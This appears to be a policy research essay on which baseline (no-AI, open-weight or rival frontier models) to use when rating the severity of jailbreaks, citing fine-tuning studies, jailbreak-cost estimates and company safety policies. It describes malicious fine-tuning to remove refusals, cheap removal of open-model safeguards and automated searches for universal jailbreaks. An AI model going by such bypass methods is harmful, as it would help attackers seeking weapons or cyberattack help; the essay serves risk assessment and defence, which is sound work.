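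Comparing with current alternatives can produce the opposite mistake. In a comment under the forum post *marginal risk is bs*, a reader imagines three developers, each with an 80% chance of building a superintelligent AI. Whichever does so first has a 90% chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is about 89%, but with only two developers it would still be about 86%. Each developer could truthfully say that it adds less than 3 percentage points, and nobody would be responsible for the rest. A further objection in the same discussion is that this way of counting ignores the possibility of coordination between developers.

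Jailbreaks can overlap in the same way. If the developer in the example fixes its flaw while the rival's model can still be jailbroken, success falls by 5 points. If only the rival fixes its flaw, success doesn't fall, because the attacker can still use the developer's flawed model. If both fix their flaws, the attacker is left with the open-weight model and success falls by 20 points. A comparison with current alternatives correctly measures what one company can achieve alone, but it greatly understates the benefit of a joint repair.

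### Reconstructing the world before AI

The no-AI baseline also gets harder to measure every year. Search engines now put AI-written answers above their results, and programming tools come with AI built in. Uplift studies often give their control group only internet access, but that now includes AI unless the researchers block it. Even then, participants may have learned techniques from a chatbot years earlier or may be reading pages that a model wrote.

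OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet California and EU law, shows how wording can let the baseline change over time. Its second tier of risk from weapons of mass destruction keeps the 2021 comparison, but its lowest tier covers models with minimal advantage over "publicly available information or search engines" and gives no date. As search engines improve, a model can become more dangerous and still have little advantage over them. California's law prevents this particular change in the baseline by excluding information that people can get from sources other than AI models.

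Historical data have a similar problem. Anterola and colleagues use the $500 billion estimate as their figure for cybercrime without AI, but that estimate came out in early 2026, after criminals had been using chatbots for several years. It probably includes some harm that AI made possible. The error may be small next to the tenfold uncertainty in the estimate, but it will grow if researchers keep updating their "no-AI" figure with recent data.

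### Frozen dates and fixed ceilings

One reply is to freeze the baseline at a stated date. The Frontier Model Forum describes developers as choosing between static historical standards and assessments of marginal risk. OpenAI's 2021 baseline is static. OpenAI also uses 2021 as its example when deciding which dangers to track. The harm must be one that attackers could not achieve at the same scale or cost with the tools of 2021 and no frontier AI. The year is somewhat arbitrary, and some language models were already on sale by then, but everyone can know what the comparison means.

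A frozen baseline still needs evidence from its date. Researchers can preserve old software and keep the results of an old control group, then give later participants the same tasks, although people's skills will have changed. If the date falls after the first capable open-weight models, they can also store the weights and run those models again years later, which they can't do with a closed model that its developer has withdrawn. A baseline from 2023 might be easier to reproduce than one from 2021, but comparing with it would leave out any danger AI had already added by then.

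Anterola and colleagues argue most clearly for a frozen baseline in discussing AI that speeds up AI research, which isn't a misuse risk. They propose an alarm if a company's models improve at least five times faster than the historical trend for three months or more. They insist on fixing the years that define the trend, because otherwise steady acceleration would raise the trend and the alarm might never sound. Their figures for Anthropic, read off a chart, illustrate this. Scores on an index of general capability rose by about 16 points a year between two models from 2024 and early 2025, by 35 a year between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and by 54 a year between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. The last pace is 3.3 times the fixed trend but only 1.5 times the pace before it.

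Fixing the baseline at a set date shows the total risk that AI has added, but it doesn't help a developer decide which flaw to fix first. A mixed rule can do both by setting a fixed limit on the total risk AI adds and using current alternatives to rank individual flaws. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* leans towards this approach. It accepts that comparing a new model with other available models can be valuable, but rejects a chain of such comparisons as the basis for open-weight releases.

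Suppose the ceiling is 25 points above the no-AI baseline. In the series of ten models, the sixth brings the total to 24 points and the seventh would bring it to 28, so the seventh needs stronger safeguards even though it adds only 4. For the attacker with four options, AI has added 40 points. Fixing the flaw lowers that to 35, which is still too high, and fixing the rival's model as well lowers it to 20, which is under the ceiling. If the developer went by the ranking, it could put off its own repair, which removes only 5 points, in favor of more useful ones. Under the ceiling, the case would stay open until both companies had acted.

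OpenAI combines the two kinds of baseline differently. It uses 2021 as its baseline for judging whether a model is dangerous in biology, but Williams and colleagues report that it may relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally capable model without comparable protection. OpenAI says it would do so only if this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and that it would stay more protective than the rival. Those conditions limit each adjustment but not the total, so small adjustments could still add up.

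A ceiling, however, puts the whole burden on the developers who arrive last. In the series of ten, the first six use up 24 of the 25 points, so the seventh has to add safeguards that they avoided. Someone also has to choose the ceiling. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that established industries typically have explicit methods for deciding how much risk to tolerate, whereas AI developers mostly rely on capability thresholds.

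The ceiling may also be impossible to meet. If an open-weight model alone raised the attacker's chance of success from 10% to 40%, no developer of a closed model could remove those 30 points by fixing its own product. Governments would then have to raise the ceiling openly or reduce the attacker's chances in some other way, such as by paying for faster software repairs in hospitals.

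## The case for comparing with open-weight models

A company can repair its closed model or switch it off, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, but nobody can do either to a model that the public has already downloaded. Supporters of the open-weight baseline argue that attackers can therefore do at least what these models allow, and that a flaw in another model matters only to the extent that it lets them do more.

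### A floor that no company can lower

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) explains why the floor is so hard to remove. Developers of closed models can undo their mistakes, as OpenAI did in April 2025 when it returned to an earlier version of GPT-4o after outsiders found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot do this for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download more than 3 million times a month. Anyone who runs an open model can turn off the filters that came with it, and people have already retrained thousands of open text models to stop refusing requests.

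In the example from the first section, the attacker succeeds 30% of the time with an open-weight model and 50% of the time with the flawed model. If closed developers all fixed their models, the attacker could still use the open-weight model, so the fixes would lower the success rate by at most 20 points. Comparing the flawed model with the open-weight model measures exactly this difference.

The open-weight baseline is also harder to abuse than the peer baseline. Two companies with equally weak safeguards can each point to the other and call their own flaw harmless. With the open-weight baseline, they can make that claim only if an open-weight model gives the same help, and outsiders can check this by downloading the model and trying the tasks.

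The floor set by open-weight models can still rise suddenly when a new model is released, and defenders can lower it by fixing the software that attackers rely on. But no company can lower it by improving its own safeguards.

### The marginal-risk framework

The method behind this baseline comes from a debate about whether companies should publish weights at all. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argued that it isn't enough to show that an open model could help with an attack. One also has to ask what the model adds to the tools that attackers already have. Their framework has six steps:

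1. Identify the threat, including who would attack and how.
2. Estimate the existing risk, without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, again without open models.
4. Gather evidence of the marginal risk, meaning what open models add once those defences have done their work.
5. Judge how easily people could defend against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They applied the framework to several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and concluded that existing research was too limited to show how much open models added to the risk.

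Using the framework to grade a jailbreak changes the role of open models. Kapoor and colleagues wanted to assess those models, but here they become part of the existing risk in step 2, and the jailbreak takes their place in step 4. The steps about defences are easy to overlook when adapting the framework this way. Two jailbreaks could each add 10 points to an attacker's success in a laboratory test, but they shouldn't get the same rating if one produces phishing emails that mail filters already catch and the other produces attacks that nothing catches.

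### How OpenAI measured the baseline for gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI carried out one of the most detailed comparisons of this kind, reported in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025). Its researchers objected to the usual practice of testing how often an open model refuses harmful requests, because a determined attacker will retrain the model first, so the refusal rate is little guide to what the attacker could do with it.

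They therefore tried to build the most dangerous version of gpt-oss that an attacker could, a process they call malicious fine-tuning. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, specialist data and perhaps millions of dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They trained the larger of the two gpt-oss models to comply with unsafe requests, which brought its refusals of them close to 0% without making it less capable. They then trained one version to do biology using a web browser, and another on 264 hacking puzzles.

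For biology, they compared the result with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that doesn't refuse. That version represented what an attacker might get by jailbreaking o3. For cyber, they compared gpt-oss only with o3.

| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against open-weight models |
| --- | --- | --- |
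| Practical knowledge that experts rarely write down | 1 point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long answers about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Worse | Significantly better |
| Four outside biology tests, on average | About level | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser |
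| Professional-level hacking puzzles | Worse | Not compared |
| Attacks on simulated networks, without hints | Both 0% | Not compared |

The training improved the biology scores substantially, although the model still fell short of human experts at debugging protocols. The training barely changed the cyber scores. The model had never refused those tasks, and it mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up on a promising approach. No other method the researchers tried added more than 4 percentage points. They estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to reach 75% on the professional puzzles. An attacker searching downloaded code in private could perhaps make that many attempts, but making them on a live system would probably attract attention.

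Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to the biological help available from open models but did not substantially advance the frontier. They gave the comparison with existing technology more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases, because the company would have no meaningful way to intervene after release. OpenAI was judging a product that it wanted to release. Wallace and colleagues write that their findings contributed to the decision, which also drew on OpenAI's assessment of likely threats and available safeguards.

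The researchers did not fine-tune the rival open models or give them the same tools. An attacker could do both, so the study understates what was already available and overstates what gpt-oss added. This bias makes OpenAI's finding of only a small increase in biology more credible. A closed developer would face the same bias. If testers judged a jailbreak of o3 by comparing it with unmodified rival models, the jailbreak would look worse than it was.

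The cyber evidence is weaker for this purpose because it doesn't compare gpt-oss with other open-weight models. It shows that gpt-oss was no better than o3, which OpenAI considered well below its threshold for dangerous cyber capability. That supports a claim about absolute risk, but it doesn't show how capable other open-weight models already were.

The open-weight baseline also changed during the study. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late for the external biology tests, which left DeepSeek R1-0528 as the only open-weight comparison there.

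### How far open models are behind

Casper and colleagues cite older estimates that open models lag 6 to 12 months behind the frontier. More recent measurements put the gap at about half that. The research group Epoch AI estimates 4 months in an analysis cited in *BioTIER* (2026), a paper on when models should refuse biological requests.

For cyber, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports on two recent open models, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai and DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 separate tasks, which ranged from novice to expert level. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from 4 months earlier, and V4-Pro matched one from 5 months earlier. On the simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost 7 months older. AISI treats the network result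 as weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests. In 2025, AISI's internal tests had put the gap between open and closed models at 6 to 10 months.

GLM-5.2 differed from its closed rivals more in how often it refused than in capability. SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risks, found it only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, which relays a TechCrunch report. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks or the biology tasks with both harmful and legitimate uses. Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber test on it, which leaves the cyber comparison between the two models incomplete. The comparison still matters because an attacker might need a jailbreak to get help from Opus 4.7 that GLM-5.2 provides without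 one.

CAISI, the US government's testing centre, rated GLM-5.2's safeguards somewhat more favourably. It found them potentially more robust against jailbreaks than those of other Chinese open-weight models, though they allowed the model to help develop exploits. It also noted that people who host the model themselves can get around its safeguards.

Newer open models have since overtaken GLM-5.2. CAISI found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 was better at developing exploits. Z.ai then announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai held back the model's weights for two weeks because of its cyber abilities.

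After GLM-5.3 was released, Anthropic researchers compared it with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months earlier and kept from the general public (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). Vonk (2026) gives the scores in *Open weights, no brakes*, a blog post about the findings. GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit for a known browser bug in 50 of 410 attempts (12.2%), and Mythos Preview did so in 56 (13.7%). If the attempts were independent, a gap this small could easily be chance. On a harder test of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% and Mythos Preview in 6%, while GLM-5.2 had scored zero.

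Anthropic had an incentive to find GLM-5.3, a competitor's model, dangerous, because that finding makes its own safeguards look better and raises the baseline against which others will judge jailbreaks of Claude. But CAISI's separate assessment, which Fasano and colleagues quote, also rates GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

### What a lag does to a severity rating

The scores on the harder test show how quickly a rating can change. Suppose a jailbreak had given attackers everything that Mythos Preview could do. Measured against GLM-5.2, it would have added 6 percentage points. Measured against GLM-5.3, it would have added 2. One release would have removed two thirds of the measured uplift. (With 100 tasks, each point is a single task, so the exact fraction means little.)

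A flaw in a frontier model adds harm over the open-weight baseline only until open models catch up. A simple version of the calculation is

added harm = h × min(D, max(0, L − a))

where h is the extra harm per month while no open model can do the same, D is the number of months the flaw stays usable, L is the lag in months, and a is the number of months between the model's launch and the start of the misuse. The table assumes $10 million of extra harm a month and a flaw that stays usable for three months.

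| When misuse starts | Lag of 4 months | Lag of 5 months | Lag of 7 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At launch | $30 million | $30 million | $30 million |
| 4 months after launch | $0 | $10 million | $30 million |
| 6 months after launch | $0 | $0 | $10 million |

AISI's range of 4 to 7 months is narrow for an AI forecast, but in the middle row it covers everything from zero to the maximum. A developer could therefore justify very different ratings for the same flaw using only plausible figures.

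The formula treats every month of the lead as equally valuable, which is probably wrong. AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders. Fasano and colleagues report that organisations with early access to Mythos Preview used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. A jailbreak in the first month would reach attackers before defenders had fixed many of these vulnerabilities, so it could do more damage than the same jailbreak in the fourth month. The harm can also outlast the lead, because an attacker who steals a hospital's records in May still has them when an open model catches up in September.

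The lag measures only how long open developers took to match an older closed model. AISI cautions that its result doesn't predict whether they will match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. GLM-5.3 largely matched those jumps on Anthropic's exploit tests, but the next jump could take longer. A rating that relies on this baseline should name the open model and the date, and the developer should subtract only what that model can do now. Giving a flaw a low score because open models will probably catch up soon would understate its severity until they do.

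### Available is not the same as used

An open model lowers the severity of a flaw only for attackers who would actually use it. Let q be the share who would switch to the open model if the developer fixed the flaw, and suppose the rest would go back to working without AI. For an average attacker, the uplift is then

uplift = s(flaw) − [q × s(open) + (1 − q) × s(no AI)]

In the example, where the attacker succeeds 10% of the time without AI, the uplift is 20 percentage points if all attackers would switch to an open-weight model, 30 if half would, and 40 if none would. The open-weight and no-AI baselines therefore give the lowest and highest figures, and the uplift for most groups of attackers is somewhere between them.

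Cost seems to be a smaller obstacle than it once was. At the developers' advertised prices, AISI's long network test cost about $85 per run with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Those prices are for a hosted service, though, and attackers who want privacy have to find the hardware or a host that won't scrutinize what they do. Vonk puts the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards at only about $1,200, and Fasano and colleagues got around them with simple techniques in 64% to 100% of simulated tests.

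The skill needed to modify an open-weight model may not protect the public much either. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Z.ai wrote with the Chinese organisation Concordia AI, divides potential attackers into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced actors. Only the last two can make the most demanding modifications, but they can publish the modified model for anyone to download. An ordinary user's access therefore depends on whether someone more capable has already published one.

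Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, so q may be close to 1 for images. They also report that researchers have found open text models retrained specifically for malicious tasks, but q is less clear for cyberattacks and biological weapons. Download counts don't help, because they mix attackers with millions of ordinary users, and a developer can't observe what banned users do next. An attacker who takes the trouble to jailbreak a closed model when a free one would do presumably gets something extra from it, even if only convenience.

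Developers could report a range instead of assuming that every attacker would switch to an open model. In the example, the range would be 20 to 40 points, depending on how many attackers would switch. This is less tidy than reporting 20 points, but it better reflects what is known.

### Getting too little out of the open model

Weak elicitation biases the comparison in the other direction. Suppose testers measure a 30% success rate with an unmodified open model, but an attacker who retrains it and gives it better tools would reach 40%. A flaw that lets the attacker reach 50% then seems to add 20 percentage points when it actually adds 10. AISI acknowledges that its tests probably underestimate open models slightly, because it didn't try to optimise the models.

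The size of the error depends on the task. Retraining helped gpt-oss a great deal in biology but hardly at all in cyber, so an adjustment taken from one field could be badly wrong in the other. A newer model that already works well on its own could also gain more from specialist training than gpt-oss did.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows a partial remedy. Beam's developer compares the model with twelve open models, including GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, and runs each biology task three times. For one test of expert knowledge, the report gives accuracy both overall and with refusals excluded. Accuracy with refusals excluded is better for this baseline because an attacker can train the refusals away. It still isn't a worst case, since the questions a model refuses may be harder than the ones it answers, and it doesn't show what specialist training would add.

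Testers can also overstate uplift by overestimating the closed model. A jailbreak often makes a model's answers worse, so they should measure the closed model's performance with the jailbreak applied. Comparing an unrestricted internal version of the closed model with an unmodified open model would inflate the uplift twice, by overstating what an attacker could get from the closed model and understating what they could get from the open one.

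Few developers of open models publish figures that others could use instead of running their own tests. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026 and found published safety results for only 31, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which cites Reuters. Some of the models are probably closed, and the companies may have run tests privately, but someone grading a jailbreak usually can't look up the open-model baseline. They may also have only a few days to respond, which is too little time to repeat OpenAI's study. A developer or a government institute could instead keep a retrained copy of the strongest open model ready, under tight security, and test it on the tasks from each newly reported jailbreak.

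### Open releases as a source of risk

Critics object that this baseline depends on companies' choices about what to release. If a company releases a dangerous open-weight model and everyone then treats its abilities as part of the baseline, every later severity score excludes the harm that model causes.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, estimates how large that harm could be in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, written soon after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025. Greenblatt estimates that releasing open models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation, compared with a world where nobody releases such models openly and closed models have good safeguards. Most of the estimate comes from a small added chance of a pandemic as deadly as COVID-19, which Greenblatt says killed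 about 30 million people. Raising the annual chance of such a pandemic by 0.1 percentage points would add 30,000 expected deaths a year, and reaching 100,000 would take an increase of about 0.33 points. Greenblatt puts the increase at "somewhat more than 0.1%" and stresses that the estimate is very uncertain and that worse pandemics are possible.

Suppose a jailbreak of a closed model gives amateurs the same help as a newly released open-weight model. Before the open release, the jailbreak might rate as one of the most serious flaws ever found. Afterwards it would rate close to zero, although the world had become more dangerous. A company that sells closed models could reduce the measured severity of its own flaws by publishing an open model.

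Despite this estimate, Greenblatt thinks that releasing models at this level is probably beneficial overall, because outside researchers could use them to make AI safer and the public would become more aware of what AI can do. Greenblatt, who puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, gives these benefits a lot of weight, and doesn't use the estimate to argue against open release or this baseline. Greenblatt also sees little merit in opposing early releases just to set a precedent against later, more harmful ones. Someone who gives less weight to takeover, or doubts that open models do much to prevent it, could accept the same death toll estimate and conclude that release is harmful overall.

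The estimate also depends on closed models having good safeguards, which makes the reasoning circular. A closed developer can excuse a jailbreak because an open model gives the same help, while an open developer can excuse a release because attackers can jailbreak closed models. OpenAI's study allowed for the second argument by using an o3 without refusals to represent what attackers could already get. If both sides reason this way, each can treat the other's contribution to the risk as given, and nobody takes responsibility for the total. The previous section's fixed ceiling on the risk that AI adds would prevent this, because it counts both contributions.

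Still, leaving open models out of the baseline wouldn't save any of the people in Greenblatt's estimate, because a closed developer that fixes its jailbreak can't remove the help that public weights already give. The open-weight baseline is therefore a sound guide to what a fix will achieve. It is not suited to deciding whether someone should publish the next set of weights, which should be compared with a world without that release.

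### Scaling scrutiny to the distance from the frontier

In November 2026, a framework from Concordia AI and Z.ai proposed that developers decide how closely to scrutinise an open release by comparing the model with the best closed models. A model that exceeds them would get the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continued monitoring after release. A model on par with them would get standardised tests and come with shared safety guidance. A model well below them would need only simplified tests and self-governance by the industry and the open-source community.

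This concentrates effort on the releases that can most increase the capabilities available to everyone. But the frontier moves, so an open model could face lighter scrutiny just because closed models had improved. GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview at building exploits, but Anthropic had released the stronger Mythos 5 by the time GLM-5.3's weights came out. That put GLM-5.3 further behind the frontier without making it any less useful to an attacker.

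The proposal also measures how far a model trails the frontier in capability, but attackers care about which models they can use. If closed frontier models reliably refuse, an open model six months behind them can still be the best one available to an attacker. Releasing it would greatly increase what attackers can do, yet it would qualify for less scrutiny than a frontier model. Z.ai has an interest in this proposal because its models have mostly trailed the best closed ones.

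Other parts of the framework limit these problems. Under the framework, developers would estimate what a well-resourced attacker could get from the weights after retraining them, and would treat an open model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one. Any release that crosses a fixed red line would be suspended, regardless of what frontier models can do. The framework also recommends staged access, citing GLM-5.3, which selected security partners tested before the public could download it. The two-week delay added only about a tenth to defenders' existing head start of about five months.

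## The case for comparing with rival frontier models

Attackers can often use a better model than the open-weight ones. In the example from the first section, the attacker succeeds 30% of the time with an open-weight model but 45% of the time with a rival company's model whose safeguards are easy to bypass. Supporters of the peer baseline argue that a flaw matters only to the extent that it raises the attacker's success rate above 45%, because attackers will use whichever capable model is easiest to misuse.

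### Honest users and the easiest capable model

If switching between models costs nothing, an attacker's chance of success is simply that of the best model they can get to cooperate:

s = max(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ)

Repairing one model lowers s only if that model was more useful to the attacker than all the others, and then only to the level of the next most useful model. In the example, the repair lowers s from 50% to 45%.

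Fixing a vulnerability burdens honest users, because a stricter classifier usually blocks some harmless requests too. *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) shows how large this burden can get. In this work, SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, regularly gives the same biology prompts to models from ten developers. One Anthropic model answered only about 37% of the benign prompts until early November 2026, when the figure jumped to about 57%.

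Suppose a developer receives a million harmless requests and 100 attempted attacks a day, and a repair would block an extra 1% of the harmless requests. If the attackers' only alternative were open-weight models, the repair would prevent 20 successful attacks a day and block 500 harmless requests for each one. If they could also use the rival's model, the repair would prevent only five and block 2,000 harmless requests for each. The repair might still be worthwhile if the attacks could kill people, but probably not if they only deface websites.

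The formula leaves out the effort of switching. FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests AI safeguards, agrees in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that an attacker whom one model refuses will probably try several others. But it adds that the attacker may give up, or security staff may notice the attempts, before the attacker finds a model that helps. Each well-protected model makes the search longer, so fixing one model's vulnerability can prevent some attacks even when an equally useful rival remains vulnerable.

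### What companies' policies allow

Several developers have written this reasoning into their safety policies. In October 2025, Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) found that at least six of thirteen organisations with such policies compared their risks with competitors'. Microsoft and Amazon do so only indirectly, through the comparisons with existing tools described earlier, while the other four do so explicitly. The policies concern the safeguards on a whole model, whereas a severity rating concerns a single flaw, but the argument is the same.

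| Company and date of policy | What could justify lighter safeguards | Conditions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | A rival passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival releases a model with dangerous capabilities and no comparable safeguards | Confirm this rigorously, avoid a meaningful rise in overall risk, announce the change and stay more protective than the rival |
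| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Public models with similar capabilities have weaker security | None specific to this case |
| Meta, February 2025 | The threatened harm would happen even without Meta's model | None specific to this case |

The wording changes often. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the option for an "extreme emergency" and promised to consult governments first. It broadened the clause in October 2024 and revised the whole policy again in February 2026, so the May 2025 wording may no longer apply. In February 2025 Google DeepMind added a sentence making its safeguards partly dependent on what other companies did. It dropped that sentence in September but kept the clause about security.

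Only Anthropic and OpenAI gave reasons. Anthropic argued that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small", and OpenAI argued that a careless rival limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve. Williams and colleagues find this reasoning intuitively reasonable but very hard to verify. A company would have to establish that the rival's model has the dangerous capability, that it lacks comparable safeguards, and that relaxing the company's own safeguards would not meaningfully raise the total risk. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it had not yet determined whether the model had crossed a threshold, and it would presumably be worse at judging a rival's model. Rivals also keep some safeguards confidential. A company that overestimates a rival's capabilities or underestimates its safeguards can justify spending less on its own safeguards, so it has little incentive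 to look for these mistakes.

The brief leaves remedies to later work. It concludes that companies should not treat the practice as an accepted standard without much more analysis and public discussion.

The industry's own account also does not settle the question. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), the source of the warning about risk creep, also objects that fixed standards "could handicap development if other actors proceed with less stringent safeguards", and suggests that companies might harmonise their practices. The Forum's members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, the same six companies that Williams and colleagues identified. The handicap to development falls on developers, which is a weaker reason for relaxing safeguards than the burden on honest users.

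### A rival answering normally

The peer baseline favours a developer most when a rival gives the same help without a bypass, as Anthropic said GPT-5.5 did with the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. But without a bypass, rivals rarely help with weapons or serious cyberattacks. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, the technical report behind FAR.AI's announcement, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) put 360 harmful requests to four models without a jailbreak. They tried each request ten times and counted it as answered if at least one reply gave substantial harmful help. Claude Fable 5 answered none, GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro answered one each, and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 answered 15, seven of them about radiological and nuclear threats. If a jailbreak unlocked most of the 360 requests, almost all the help it gave would therefore count towards its severity when the baseline is rivals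 without jailbreaks.

A rival model's normal behaviour also varies. SecureBio has found that the same model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* adds that companies may offer one model with safeguards that vary by platform or class of customer. A useful comparison therefore has to name the date and the version of the service as well as the model.

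### A rival after a jailbreak

Someone who can jailbreak one model can presumably try to jailbreak another, so it would be unfair to compare a jailbroken model only with rivals that are working as intended. But a jailbroken rival is a realistic alternative only if jailbreaking it takes few enough resources. Timm and colleagues tried to measure the resources required.

They assembled 1,500 candidate jailbreaks from 67 building blocks, most of them adapted from public sources. A program chose 1,000 at random and an experienced tester chose the other 500. They screened every candidate on a few requests, then tried the promising ones on more. They called a candidate universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in any one of five areas, a narrower use of the word than Anthropic's. The table gives their estimate of what an attacker would spend on queries to find one such jailbreak by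 searching at random, screening candidates cheaply and stopping at the first success.

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | Over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | Over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
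| GPT-5.6 Sol | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |

FAR.AI publicised lower figures, $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These are averages, calculated by dividing the cost of the whole random search by the number of universal jailbreaks it found (63 and 18). The table's figures are closer to what a single attacker would face. But skill makes a large difference, since 385 of the tester's 500 combinations were universal against Grok 4.5 and 231 were universal against Gemini 3.1 Pro.

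"Over $14,200" means the researchers found nothing. The figure reflects the size of their search and applies only to attackers who search the same way. They left out methods that adapt to a model's responses, which tend to work better against well-protected models. They also found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, although the UK's AI Security Institute had found one within six hours. OpenAI may have fixed that vulnerability in the meantime, but a skilled team can clearly find jailbreaks that a random search misses.

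The biology column may understate how vulnerable the models are. Manual checks showed that the automated graders missed 33% of the successful jailbreak responses in biology. If the misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked on every request would have scored about 67% and failed the 75% test. They probably weren't spread evenly, since the same graders passed ten biology jailbreaks of an earlier Grok model. Still, finding no universal biology jailbreak is weaker evidence of safety than finding none in cyber, where the graders missed only 11%.

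Taken at face value, the results imply that the same kind of flaw should be rated differently in different areas. A universal jailbreak of Fable 5 for explosives would be compared with rivals that an attacker can jailbreak for a few hundred dollars, while one for biology would have no such rival among the four models.

A rival that is cheap to jailbreak also isn't necessarily useful to an attacker. Timm and colleagues checked whether answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were accurate or how much they would help an attacker. They tested the models only in conversation, not as agents that carry out long tasks. For hacking in particular, a cheap jailbreak of a mediocre model may be a poor substitute for an expensive jailbreak of Fable 5. The prices are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, and they exclude the cost of banned accounts. But once someone has found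 a jailbreak, they can share it with thousands of others for free.

If r is the share of attackers who can get past the rival's safeguards, and the others fall back on an open-weight model, the flaw in the running example adds

uplift = r × 5 + (1 − r) × 20 percentage points

A developer that assumes every attacker can use the rival model reports 5 points. If only half of attackers can manage the bypass, the correct figure is 12.5 points.

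A rival's general capability is a poor predictor of r. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about earlier tests at the UK's AI Security Institute, Davies reported that the testers had broken every system they tried, but that the time needed varied enormously. For some models it rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. General capability explained only about a tenth of the variation in how well models resisted, which suggests that resistance depends mostly on how much work the developer puts into it.

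The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record kept by the AI security company Gray Swan, gives newer measurements of the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets past a model's safeguards.

| Model, released or tested in November 2026 | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

In a public contest that Gray Swan ran the same month, the share of attempts that succeeded against each of 24 models ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

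These rates are for single successes, so they can't be compared with FAR.AI's prices for reusable jailbreaks. Suppose an attacker needs 100 answers about biological weapons, and each attempt succeeds or fails independently. At Gray Swan's rates, the attacker would need about 3,400 attempts with GPT-6.2 Astra and 1,600 with Gemini 4 Neon. In either case, the developer would have plenty of chances to notice. With a universal jailbreak that works 75% of the time, the attacker would need only about 133 attempts. A rival model that occasionally gives a harmful answer is therefore a much poorer alternative for the attacker than one with a known universal jailbreak, even if a developer could truthfully describe both as "jailbreakable".

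### A rival's unreleased model

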